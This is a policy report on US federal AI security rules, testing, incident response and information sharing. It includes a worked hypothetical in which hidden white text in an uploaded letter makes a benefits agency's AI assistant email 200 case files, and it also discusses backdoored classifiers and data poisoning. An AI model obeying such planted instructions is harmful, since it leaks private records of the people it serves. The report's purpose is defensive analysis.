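| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Report to the armed services committees on current practices, risks and gaps | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Develop a security framework for the AI it acquires and apply it to contractors | None, but a progress update was due on 16 June 2026 |
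| 1533 | Set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Name the organizations that will lead on each type of AI application | 1 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish a standard assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Assess all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress required the policy to address threats including prompt injection, which the White House left out of the plan, as well as model theft and attacks through suppliers. Another is the model serialization attack, in which someone hides malicious code in a model file so that the code runs when a user loads it. The policy must also cover testing, auditing, monitoring and staff training.

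*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that covers data poisoning, tampering, theft and insider threats. Its strictest rules must protect the most capable AI systems about as well as the government protects national security systems. The Department then has to write the requirements into its procurement rules or take similar action. This could affect companies more than anything in the toolkits, since a company that wants a contract has to accept its terms. But Congress set no deadline for finishing the framework, and it told the Secretary to weigh the security benefits of any new requirement against how much it would slow AI development.

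*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the assessment framework to include performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. Only "major" systems must go through the assessment, meaning those that have at least 500 users a year within the Department, support military operations or other departmental functions, and are tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A targeting aid used by 50 specialists would fall outside the definition even if its errors were dangerous.

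Four of the seven dates in the table had passed by late 2026. The reports and briefings go to congressional committees, so the public may not learn quickly whether the Department met its deadlines, or how well.

### Directive 505 and the missing standard

Intelligence agencies follow directives from the Director of National Intelligence. Avril Haines, President Biden's director, signed the AI directive on 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office. The director's office (ODNI) later made what it called technical amendments to reflect Trump's orders on diversity programs. As amended, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025) still relies on a risk framework that the Biden administration issued in October 2024.

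Each agency must appoint a chief AI officer, audit its AI systems periodically and track where they came from. It must also list its models in a shared registry and test for unexpected shifts in performance, although it may decide how often to test. An agency must give at least 30 days' notice of any planned change to its AI that could seriously disrupt another agency's work. Agencies can waive the minimum risk practices, but normally have to report each waiver within three days.

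The directive barely covers deliberate attacks. Staff may attack their own agency's AI, for instance as part of a test, only with approval from the agency's chief AI officer, but the directive doesn't specify which attacks to try or what result is good enough. *Title 50, §3334m* of the U.S. Code goes somewhat further. It provides for testing for attacks and other weaknesses, and requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set testing standards based on risk.

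An assurance standard could supply the missing detail. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Standards* (2009) defines a standard as specific procedures, rules or specifications for carrying out higher-level policy. The chief AI officer would issue the standard for Directive 505. The official responsible for a standard drafts it and consults experts across the intelligence community, and agencies normally have ten business days to comment. ODNI's policy office and lawyers must both agree before the official signs it.

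Directive 705 covers secure rooms for handling classified intelligence in general terms, and a separate standard, 705.1, sets the physical and technical security requirements for them. An AI standard could similarly set detailed requirements for models, such as how many attacks a tester must try before an agency uses a model.

No such standard had appeared in public by mid-2026. In July, the Federation of American Scientists' list *Intelligence Community Directives* included Directive 505 but no standard under it. The list covers only publicly available documents, and it may be out of date because it does not mention the amendments to Directive 505. The intelligence community's *AI Ethics* page offers a risk framework and interim guidance on acquiring AI models, but no assurance standard. ODNI may have issued a classified one.

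ODNI may also still be writing an AI assurance standard. In March 2026, an ODNI official described work on a policy framework and "accompanying standards" to speed the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other purposes, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). The official did not say whether the standards would cover assurance. In June, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Guidance* carried a notice that the community's policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction", which could explain a delay.

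### An image classifier from training to field use

The Army already uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to analyze satellite images and drone footage with AI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*. Suppose a program office wants something much simpler, a classifier that marks tanks in drone images so that analysts can look at them first.

| Stage | Work on the classifier | What applies |
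|---|---|---|
| Planning | The team aims to find 95% of tanks and lists camouflage and poisoned data among its concerns | Toolkit steps 1 and 2, which are voluntary |
| Training data | The contractor records where each image came from and who labeled it | Section 1513 on data poisoning, Directive 505 on provenance |
| Training | The contractor protects the images and the model file from theft and tampering | Sections 1512 and 1513 |
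| Testing | Testers try ordinary images, bad weather and deliberate deception | Toolkit steps 3 and 4, Section 1512, and Section 1533 if the system is "major" |
| Approval | An official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable | The Department's authorization to operate, Directive 505's approval process |
| Field use | Analysts check samples of the results and report errors | Toolkit step 6, Section 1512, Directive 505 on performance shifts |

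Directive 505 applies only if an intelligence agency uses the classifier. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, belongs to both the Department and the intelligence community, so it would generally have to follow both sets of rules.

Testers have to report the result for deceptive images separately, because the overall score can hide a security weakness. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of uncovered tanks but only 60% of those under a net whose pattern an enemy designed to fool it. If 2% of the tanks in the test images have such a net, the overall score is 0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 60%, or 94.3%. That is less than a percentage point below the target, and a program manager might well accept it. In a war, however, the enemy could put the net on every tank, and the classifier would then miss 40% of them.

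Defense and intelligence agencies do not have to write all their own software for testing and evaluating AI, because CDAO supports a program called JATIC that develops publicly available products for this purpose (CDAO, 2024).

A classifier could pass every test above and still have a backdoor that makes it miss any tank painted with a certain mark. Investigators would need the contractor's record of image sources to find the poisoned training images.

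Once the classifier is in the field, it may start missing tanks because snow has fallen, the drone has a new camera, or the enemy has changed its camouflage nets. Until the program office knows which cause is responsible, analysts have to check more of the images themselves.

### DARPA's research

The tests in this example build on research that DARPA has funded for years. Its program Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, announced in 2019, aimed to develop defenses that would work against many kinds of attack instead of one. The researchers did not find a general defense, but they released a public testbed called Armory, where developers can try out attacks and defenses under the same conditions.

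In 2025 DARPA started another program, SABER, to create a team of specialists who attack military AI as an enemy would. It aims to test how well AI systems withstand these attacks in realistic battlefield conditions, where an attacker has to get a physical object in front of a sensor rather than edit an image file.

DARPA ran its Explainable AI program from 2017 to 2021 to help users understand a model's decisions and judge when to trust them. Its own review afterwards found that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need the help. An explanation can also make a user too confident in a wrong answer, so an analyst who sees why a classifier labeled an object as a tank still has to look at the image.

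### Does security speed up adoption or slow it down?

Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's chief of Responsible AI, has argued that assurance helps the military adopt AI faster. Soldiers will not rely on a system they distrust, and an office that finds a serious flaw late has to go back and fix it. Johnson and Hanna (2024) argued in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* that assurance sustains the country's military advantage. In September 2025, Johnson (2025) was still saying that soldiers' trust speeds adoption, under the slogan "Build Trust, Drive Adoption, Field First". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* similarly called the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a false one.

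These arguments come from people who run or favor such programs, and none includes a comparison of how long it took to field systems with and without early security work. The case is stronger where one office can reuse another's tests. Section 1533 requires the assessment framework to let the Department use other agencies' assessments, and ODNI has set up a shared repository of security authorizations. The lack of common rules can also waste time. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, so each program office had to work out for itself what to ask of suppliers.

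The opposing worry is that commanders under pressure to move fast will cut testing short, and Hegseth's memo gives good grounds for it. He listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the blockers to eliminate and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The memo required the Department of War to measure how quickly its main projects deployed AI and how much people used it, but did not require it to count security failures.

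The Pentagon has also reduced the staff available for this work. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office that oversees operational tests of weapons to 46 people, about half its former size. CDAO lost many senior leaders and technical employees and closed its technology directorate, according to DefenseScoop, although a CDAO official said the closure had "minimal mission impact". CDAO also lost standing in August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the research and engineering branch. It had reported directly to the deputy secretary since its creation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*.

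This is evidence of pressure and reduced capacity. It does not prove that any particular system reached the field with too little testing. The cost of a shorter test is easy to calculate, though. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below p when

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

To show that a system's failure rate is below 1%, testers need about 300 tests without a failure. If they have time for only 100, they can show that it is below about 3%. Better planning and automation can speed up the tests, but skipping some always weakens the evidence. Even 300 successes are little evidence that the system would withstand an enemy searching for an input that makes it fail.

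A 30-day target makes this problem worse for commercial models, because each new version may have different weaknesses and the 30 days start again with every release. The target is less of a problem for small changes to a system whose risks the testers already know.

The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive requirements that Congress set in the NDAA. But Congress left the details of the tests to the Pentagon, so the board might still be able to waive a test that appears only in Pentagon policy. Lawfare warned that the assessment framework could be less focused on safety than Section 1533 suggests. It saw more agreement between Congress and Hegseth on cybersecurity, which both treat as part of using AI well.

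Lawmakers also feel pressure to move quickly. For fiscal 2027, a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed a section on a "Rapid Deployment Framework" for AI models.

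## How federal agencies respond to an incident and what AI changes

If an AI system at a civilian agency leaked data today, the agency would respond with procedures designed for ordinary computers. CISA publishes the playbooks that civilian agencies follow, and NIST publishes a more general incident response guide. In the plan, the White House wanted both to cover AI. By early December 2026, NIST had held a workshop and announced plans for new guidelines, but CISA does not appear to have revised its playbooks.

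### Who declares an incident and what CISA can order

Each agency declares its own incidents. Federal law makes the head of the agency responsible for its information security, and the chief information security officer usually directs the response. Staff in a security operations center watch the agency's networks, and once they identify an incident they normally have an hour to report it to CISA. The agency must also decide whether the incident is "major", which broadly means likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health. If it is, the agency must notify Congress within seven days.

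President Biden ordered the playbooks in May 2021 after a series of breaches in federal systems and critical infrastructure, according to Nextgov's *CISA Launches Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021). CISA published them that November, one for incidents and one for vulnerabilities. Industrial Cyber's *CISA reveals federal government cybersecurity incident and vulnerability response playbooks* lists their contents as criteria for responding, thresholds for reporting and coordination, and common definitions. CISA also meant them for contractors that run systems for an agency and for technology companies with agency contracts, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. A company that supplies an AI model to an agency could therefore be covered.

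Agencies use the incident playbook when they have confirmed malicious activity and have either declared a major incident or cannot yet rule one out. CISA excluded from the playbook incidents that seem to result only from unintentional behavior. The affected agency prepares, detects and analyzes the problem, contains it, removes the cause, restores service and reviews what happened, keeping CISA informed throughout. CISA then reviews the agency's results.

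CISA can issue binding operational directives, which civilian agencies must obey, but it cannot simply take over an agency's response. In his June 2026 order on AI and cybersecurity, Trump gave CISA 30 days to issue at least one directive or other guidance to speed up the defense of civilian systems. Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) reported that a directive on securing large language models was expected within days.

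The directive CISA published the following week was about patching ordinary software. Agencies may have as little as three days to patch the most dangerous vulnerabilities, according to ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026). When CISA analyzed one agency's systems, only 1% of the vulnerabilities fell into that category, and most patches could wait until the next system upgrade. CISA also warned that a patch generally does not remove an intruder who is already in the system, so agencies must also look for signs of a break-in.

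A three-day patching deadline works only if a patch exists. Developers rarely have one for a flaw in what a model has learned, so a directive on AI systems would have to require other measures, such as records of prompts, narrower permissions or a tested way to switch the system off.

### NIST's response life cycle

NIST (2025) finalized the third revision of its guide, Special Publication 800-61, on 3 April 2025, less than four months before the White House released the plan. The guide defines an event as anything observable that happens on a computer system, such as a login. An adverse event, such as a power failure, is one with a bad consequence, whatever its cause. For an incident, the guide uses the definition in federal law, under which something that endangers information counts only if it does so "without lawful authority".

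NIST's 2012 guidance described incident response as a cycle of four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. Incidents were relatively rare then, and teams usually dealt with one in a day or two, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). A separate team could handle the problem and write up the lessons afterwards. Incidents are now frequent, and recovery often takes weeks or months. Nelson and colleagues therefore spread the work across the six functions of the Cybersecurity Framework and advise organizations to share lessons as soon as they learn them.

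| Function | Aim | Example for an AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set strategy, expectations and policy | Decide who may switch the assistant off |
| Identify | Understand current risks | List every database and account the assistant can reach |
| Protect | Put safeguards in place | Stop it from sending email outside the agency |
| Detect | Find and analyze possible attacks | Look for file transfers that no task required |
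| Respond | Act on a detected incident | Revoke the assistant's access and save the evidence |
| Recover | Restore what the incident damaged | Return the assistant to service with fewer permissions |

Organizations carry out the first three functions all the time. These functions reduce the number of incidents and make the remaining ones easier to handle.

The guide contains few technical instructions because Nelson and colleagues concluded that the details of incident response change too often, and vary too much between technologies, to maintain in one publication. The six functions therefore fit AI systems without rewriting, but responders have to look elsewhere to learn how to examine a model.

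### What the plan would add

The White House cited fly-away kits as an example of the technical capabilities that should account for AI. A typical kit holds laptops, storage drives and software for copying disks and recording network traffic. These tools may not capture what a language model read before it acted. A kit for AI incidents could add software for exporting prompts and an agent's activity records, and an isolated environment for testing a copy of the system. A portable kit is of limited use, though, if the model runs in a vendor's data center that responders have no right to enter.

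The plan would also have security chiefs consult AI officers, privacy officials and CAISI where appropriate. This makes sense because an AI officer is more likely than a security chief to know which parts of the agency depend on a particular model. The privacy official can advise on exposed personal records, and CAISI has tested models from several developers.

Consultation takes time. The White House did not specify whether security chiefs should consult others during every AI incident or only serious ones, or whether they may act first and consult later. If attackers exploited a weakness in a widely used model, many of the about one hundred civilian agencies could call CAISI at once. Agencies could avoid most of the delay by agreeing in advance on what to shut down and who can order it.

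No AI revision of the playbooks was publicly known by early December 2026. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021) is the original edition, and the newest public copy seems to be CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which predates the plan. CISA could have shared a draft with agencies privately. Under the plan, agencies are to update their own playbooks to match CISA's changes, so they have a reason to wait, but they can add AI procedures now.

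In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA issued voluntary practices for AI developers, which NIST described as progress on the plan's incident response recommendation, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### A benefits assistant leaks records

Suppose an agency that pays disability benefits gives its caseworkers an AI assistant. A vendor runs the model, and the agency's own software connects it to a case database, a document store and an email service. An attacker files a claim and uploads a doctor's letter with one line in white type on a white background. The line is an instruction to email 200 recent case files to an address that looks like a clinic's. When a caseworker asks for a summary of the letter, the assistant writes a good one and also sends the files.

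The agency had made the usual preparations for an incident. It had an inventory of its servers, backups of its data and a list of people to call. But the inventory did not include the accounts and keys that its software had created for the assistant. The five-country guidance on AI agents from CISA and its partners would have helped at this stage. It recommends threat modeling, which means working out in advance how someone might attack a system. A team that asked what would happen if a claimant uploaded a hostile document might have noticed that the assistant had no need to email strangers.

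#### Detection

The assistant used its own accounts and did only what they permitted. The attacker did not steal a password or install malicious software. On a network monitor, the leak looks like the agency's email service sending attachments to a clinic, which happens every day. The only clear sign of an attack is in the text that the model read.

According to ExecutiveGov, one of the main weaknesses that participants identified at a NIST workshop in May 2026 is that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may miss prompt injections, changes in a model's behavior and unauthorized actions by agents. In the example, the agency learns of the leak five weeks later, when a claimant complains that a caller who knew her diagnosis tried to defraud her.

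#### Analysis

The agency can declare an incident without knowing the cause, because someone outside the agency now has confidential records they have no right to. Choosing the right response is harder, because the email logs show that 200 files were sent outside the agency but not whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a software bug or a dishonest caseworker.

The assistant's prompts would probably settle the question, but the agency did not save them, and the vendor deleted its own copies after 30 days. Robert Saul, who runs the incident response team at Amazon Web Services (AWS), described this problem at the workshop. His *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (2026) reported that customers lack records of prompts and answers, model versions and agents' decisions, and that no one can recover evidence that was never collected. He advised organizations to keep logs at least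 as long as they usually take to detect a problem.

Evidence about the assistant is spread across several organizations:

| Evidence | Question it answers | Likely holder in this example |
|---|---|---|
| The uploaded letter | Where did the instruction come from? | The agency |
| Prompts and answers | What did the model read and write? | The vendor, for 30 days |
| Record of the assistant's actions | Which files did it open and send? | The agency, in several separate logs |
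| Model version and settings | Can investigators repeat the test? | The vendor |
| List of accounts and keys | What else could the assistant reach? | Partly the agency, partly its cloud provider |

Investigators eventually find the white text in the letter and want to confirm that it caused the leak. They could expect ordinary software to give the same result for the same input, but a language model may respond differently each time. If this model follows the hidden text in 3% of attempts, close to the average success rate in the 2026 competition on hijacking agents, the team has a 54% chance (0.97^20) of not seeing the failure in 20 tests. It would need 99 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

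The investigators must use fake records and a blocked email connection in their tests, or they might repeat the leak. They also need to test the version of the model that sent the files. If the vendor has updated the model in the past five weeks, the investigators would learn little about that version from even hundreds of clean results on the new one.

#### Containment

Responders usually contain an intrusion by disconnecting the infected computer, but here no computer is infected. The assistant uses a separate set of credentials for each of three services, and all three sets stay valid after the user closes the chat window. If the hidden line had also made the assistant create a forwarding rule in the email service, the service would keep sending messages out after the agency switched the assistant off.

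The team therefore has to find and revoke the credentials. Security specialists call these accounts, keys and tokens non-human identities because they belong to software. Saul has found that they are often missing from responders' inventories, so a team cannot tell how far a compromise might spread or what will stop working once it revokes them.

In the example, the assistant shares its database account with the software that prints payment letters, so revoking the account stops both the leak and the letters. Saul warned that customers often improvise at this point, and that containment can then do more damage than the attacker did. He gave no figures or named cases, and AWS sells services for this kind of preparation, but the risk is plausible wherever programs share accounts. He recommended writing a decision tree for each AI component that lists the options, the consequences of each, and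 who has the authority to accept them.

#### Eradication, recovery and review

The agency removes the letter and searches for copies, because the assistant could follow the same instruction again if another caseworker opens one. The agency cannot patch the model, but it can change its own software to stop the assistant from sending email. It can also give the assistant a separate database account with access to only one claim at a time.

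Caseworkers read the letters themselves until the assistant is back in service. The agency also has to notify the people whose records leaked. Its privacy official needs to know which 200 files were involved, and the answer depends on how well the agency logged the assistant's actions.

The contract with the vendor determines how much more the agency can learn. At the NIST workshop, participants warned that model providers, resellers and cloud companies may control the technical records and the means to fix the system. They wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notification and commitments to preserve evidence. If the agency bought the model through a reseller, it may have no direct claim on the company that keeps the prompts. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, complained that the October practices left victims exposed.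 He co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest.

An agency would normally keep its final review internal, though it might send a report to CISA. Senator Edward Markey proposed a more public process in September 2026. His bill would create a five-member board, with no power to regulate, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks.

### What the NIST workshop found

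NIST held the workshop on 14 May 2026 to start carrying out its part of the plan. More than 400 people took part, including speakers from CrowdStrike, AWS, Google and the AI Incident Database. NIST divided the program between attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse or malfunction, and asked breakout groups to discuss how practitioners handle each.

The speakers disagreed that AI needs an entirely new kind of response. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued that existing plans do not already cover AI, but that organizations do not have to start again. In his abstract, which NIST (2026) published, he writes that the classic life cycle still applies but has a "crack" in each phase that AI agents widen. For example, signs of an attack move into the model's reasoning, and responders have to contain an agent by limiting what it is allowed to do, because cutting off part of the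 network may not be enough.

The benefits case supports Lambros's argument. The agency still has to detect the leak, contain it and recover, and it would gain little by renaming those tasks. Its difficulties come from missing records, forgotten credentials and a weak contract, all of which it could have dealt with beforehand.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reached a similar conclusion. Its *AI Incident Response* (2026) still uses the four phases from NIST's 2012 guide, even though NIST has replaced them. It adds a category for incidents that arise when people interact with an AI system, and it treats monitoring as a separate subject that organizations should settle before they work out the response phases.

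NIST also reviewed guides from other bodies, including the *Incident Response Approach Book* by Japan's AI Safety Institute, whose technology lead, Nimura Kazuaki, spoke at the workshop. NIST's *AI Incident Management* lists it with guides from the investment firm IQT and Carnegie Mellon University. NIST can borrow from these guides when it writes its new guidelines.

NIST published the findings on 2 November 2026 as Internal Report 8621. The participants wanted better monitoring of what happens between a model's input and its output, which they called reasoning-layer telemetry. They also wanted common formats for reporting incidents, so that agencies could compare records. They wanted exercises in which teams rehearse their response to the failure of an AI agent. They recommended keeping detailed records of each deployed model, its data sources, its agents and the outside suppliers it depends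 on.

Better monitoring can conflict with privacy. In the benefits case, complete prompt logs would have helped investigators, but they would also have contained thousands of diagnoses and home addresses. An attacker who broke into the logs might get more than the 200 files. MeriTalk reported that participants recognized this conflict. The agency could encrypt the logs, restrict who can read them and delete them after a set period, but each precaution may slow an investigation or destroy evidence.

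It is unclear how well reasoning-layer telemetry would work. Investigators can record prompts, answers and actions fairly reliably, but a model's explanation of its own behavior is weaker evidence because it may leave out what influenced the result. For the leaked files, a record that the assistant opened a letter and then emailed strangers would be more useful than the assistant's explanation of why it did so.

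The report summarizes expert opinion and does not measure how often these problems occur. Several speakers also worked for companies that sell security products or AI services. Their agreement is still informative, because people who respond to incidents for a living named the same gaps in records, credentials and responsibilities.

The next steps in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), none of which has a deadline, include updating Special Publication 800-61 and exploring resources to help model developers prepare for incidents. NIST is considering one part for attacks on AI systems and possibly another for misuse and malfunction. The next steps also include looking at NIST's guides to log management and information sharing, setting up a community for exchanging lessons, and convening a group on monitoring and containing agents.

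### Attacks that move faster than the response

On 30 November 2026 CISA issued an alert about attackers who use AI agents. It named five tools, including ARTEX and Cairn, that let a language model direct agents through the stages of a break-in. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) reports "numerous incidents" at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

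In *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Greig (2026) reports that CISA would not tell reporters how many federal agencies were affected. In the weeks before the alert, the Treasury, the Justice Department, the FBI and many other federal bodies had disclosed breaches. Greig did not attribute all of those breaches to AI tools, so they can't be used to count AI attacks. Commercial response firms told Reuters that they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the previous month than a year earlier, so an agency that relies on one of them in an emergency might have to wait for help.

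The attackers use familiar methods and exploit familiar weaknesses, but they work faster and reach more targets. Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing the target. MeriTalk cited research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the first infection.

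Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes Florian Roth, head of research at Nextron Systems, who pointed out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but people can still take an hour to decide whether to take an important system offline. He recommended giving attackers less to reach by removing services, plugins and old credentials that nobody needs.

CISA advised organizations to name the people who can carry out containment measures and to approve and test those measures in advance. If the White House's consultation rule also applied before an incident, a security chief could agree on shutdown rules with the AI officer and the privacy official, then act as soon as an incident began. Otherwise, files could be lost while the agency was still arranging a call.

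John Harmon, a vice president at Elastic, argued that defenders should automate too, using AI agents to sort alerts and help with the response while people keep control of critical decisions. Elastic sells security software, but the speed of the attacks makes his argument hard to dismiss. However, a defensive agent reads emails, logs and files that an attacker may have written, so hidden instructions in them can manipulate it too. An agency could reasonably let such an agent disconnect one laptop without approval but require a person's approval before it shuts down a payment system.

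The alert does not substitute for an AI revision to the playbooks. CISA was warning about criminals and foreign governments that use AI to attack ordinary networks, whereas the benefits assistant was an AI system that was itself attacked. CISA told organizations to practice collecting disk images, memory captures and other files, but an agency could follow this advice perfectly and still have no record of its assistant's prompts.

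### Staff and coordination

CISA has to write the new playbooks while helping with real incidents, and with fewer staff. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* that the agency was rebuilding after staffing cuts in October 2026. Its new strategy set a one-year schedule for reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that CISA gave its staff guidance in November on what senior officials need to know about major risks, the country's preparedness and CISA's own ability to respond. Reviews like these could reveal shortages of AI specialists, but they also take up the remaining staff's time.

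The White House also left CISA out of the AI task force it set up in autumn 2026, according to Geller (2026) in *As the White House touts its AI task force*. Experts told Geller that CISA's absence could make it harder for the group to work with critical infrastructure operators. Their concern is reasonable, because CISA already advises these operators and answers their calls when something goes wrong. The task force would have to build its own contacts with them or go through CISA anyway.

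CAISI has many tasks under the plan and may lose three senior officials to the White House. The move could bring them closer to the people who make decisions in a crisis, but could leave the center with fewer experienced staff to help an agency whose AI assistant is leaking data.

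## Sharing vulnerabilities and reporting incidents

After the leak at the benefits agency, three outside groups would want to know what happened. Other organizations with AI assistants would want a description of the attack so they could watch for it. The companies that supplied the assistant would need technical details to fix it. CISA would want a report so it could check whether other agencies had the same problem.

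Organizations that might be attacked share threat intelligence with each other, including suspicious addresses, malicious files and attackers' methods. Vulnerability disclosures go to someone who can fix the flaw, usually in confidence until a fix exists. Incident reports go to a government body and describe something that has already gone wrong.

The plan promotes information sharing through an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) and the sharing of known vulnerabilities with companies. It does not create a duty to report incidents.

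### How a sharing center works

President Clinton called for information sharing and analysis centers in a 1998 directive on critical infrastructure, and the financial industry set one up the following year. Most centers are nonprofits funded by their members. A bank that discovers a new fraud sends the details to its center, where analysts check them, compare them with other reports and remove the bank's name. They then alert the other members, who can block the attacker in advance.

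Members often use the Traffic Light Protocol to limit how far a warning may spread. Red information is only for the people who receive it directly. Recipients can share amber information with others in their organization and with clients who need it, green information with the wider security community, and clear information with anyone.

A center that serves multiple industries would be a first, according to Cybersecurity Dive, but it makes sense for AI because a hospital, a bank and a power company may all use the same model. If a hidden instruction hijacks the hospital's assistant, it might also work on the bank's, but a warning sent only to other hospitals could reach the bank too late. A center that included model developers could also warn the people best placed to reduce the risk.

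In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's center, proposes using the existing centers instead. IT-ISAC has an interest here, since a new center might compete with it for members. Still, security staff already know and trust the people at their own industry's center, and few hospitals would want to pay for two. DHS could avoid much of the duplication by having the AI-ISAC send its alerts through the existing centers.

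In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, said a draft memo on setting up the AI-ISAC was circulating among agencies. He had no completion date and described an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Andersen wanted to settle the relationship with industry first so companies would not feel the need to create a rival group later.

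DHS does not appear to have opened the center by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan came out. Money could be one obstacle, because CISA stopped funding the existing center for state and local governments in September 2025. A private Florida organization with the same name announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (AI-ISAC, 2025), but it is not the federal center that the White House proposed.

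CISA has built a new framework, ANCHOR-CI, for meeting with industry. *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security* (Edwards, 2026) describes four types of councils, authorized for an initial two years. CISA could use the framework to bring several industries together to discuss AI threats. In an emergency, discussion is less useful than a center whose analysts can check a report and send out a warning the same day.

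### Reporting to CISA or to competitors

Companies can already send information about AI to CISA under the voluntary playbook it published in January 2025, the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook. It came from the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with companies and other governments, and defines incidents in terms close to those of federal law. The procedure has five steps:

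1. The company uses a checklist to describe the problem, how it found it, which AI system was affected and what it has done so far.
2. It marks the information with a Traffic Light Protocol color and sends it to CISA.
3. CISA's staff check the information and compare it with what they have from other sources.
4. CISA warns other agencies, companies or the public, within the limits of the marking.
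5. In a serious case, CISA brings the affected organizations together to coordinate a response.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable AI models, announced that all its members had signed a separate agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new capabilities. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

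| | CISA's playbook | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Who can share | AI developers, suppliers and users that choose to take part | Companies that signed the agreement |
| Subject | Attacks on AI systems and vulnerabilities in them | Flaws, threats and capabilities of the most advanced models |
| First recipient | CISA | Other members |
| Who else may learn of it | Agencies, infrastructure operators or the public, depending on the marking | Whoever the agreement allows, though its full terms do not appear to be public |

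The Forum suits technical details that a developer would not want to share widely. If one member discovers a way around its model's safeguards, the others can test their own models before criminals learn of it. But the benefits agency is a customer, not a member, so it would depend on its vendor for a warning. CISA can reach many more organizations, but a developer may hesitate to tell a government agency about its own mistakes.

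### The law that protects companies that share

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to reduce that hesitation. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that companies are exempt from antitrust liability for sharing threat information under the law. They keep their trade secrets and legal privilege, and the public cannot obtain the information through open records requests. Federal agencies may use it only for limited purposes.

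Congress has let this law lapse twice, for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and again in early 2026. The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). The House voted to extend it through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, but the Senate had not started debating its own version by early November.

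Business groups warned in July that another lapse would endanger federal information sharing on AI and cybersecurity, Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported. However, Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) found that the first lapse, in 2025, seemed to have had little effect on sharing. That lapse was short, though, and companies might behave differently if they did not expect Congress to restore the protection.

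Even when the law is in force, it may not cover every AI problem. It protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A company that describes how an attacker got around a model's safeguards would probably qualify, but protection is less certain for a company that reports that its own agent deleted a customer's files with no attacker involved. The House bill would add a definition of AI to the law, but that alone would not settle whether such a report is about a cyber threat.

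### What Executive Order 14306 requires

In Executive Order 14306, Trump gave the Secretary of Defense, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to bring AI vulnerabilities and compromises into their existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities. This includes tracking, responding to and reporting incidents, and sharing indicators of compromise for AI systems.

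An indicator of compromise is a clue that an attack has happened. For an ordinary virus, it might be the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A fingerprint can also identify a known model file that someone has tampered with. It is much less useful against prompt injection, because an attacker can reword the hidden instruction so that it no longer matches the indicator. Agencies would also have to share descriptions of attackers' methods and of the suspicious actions that follow.

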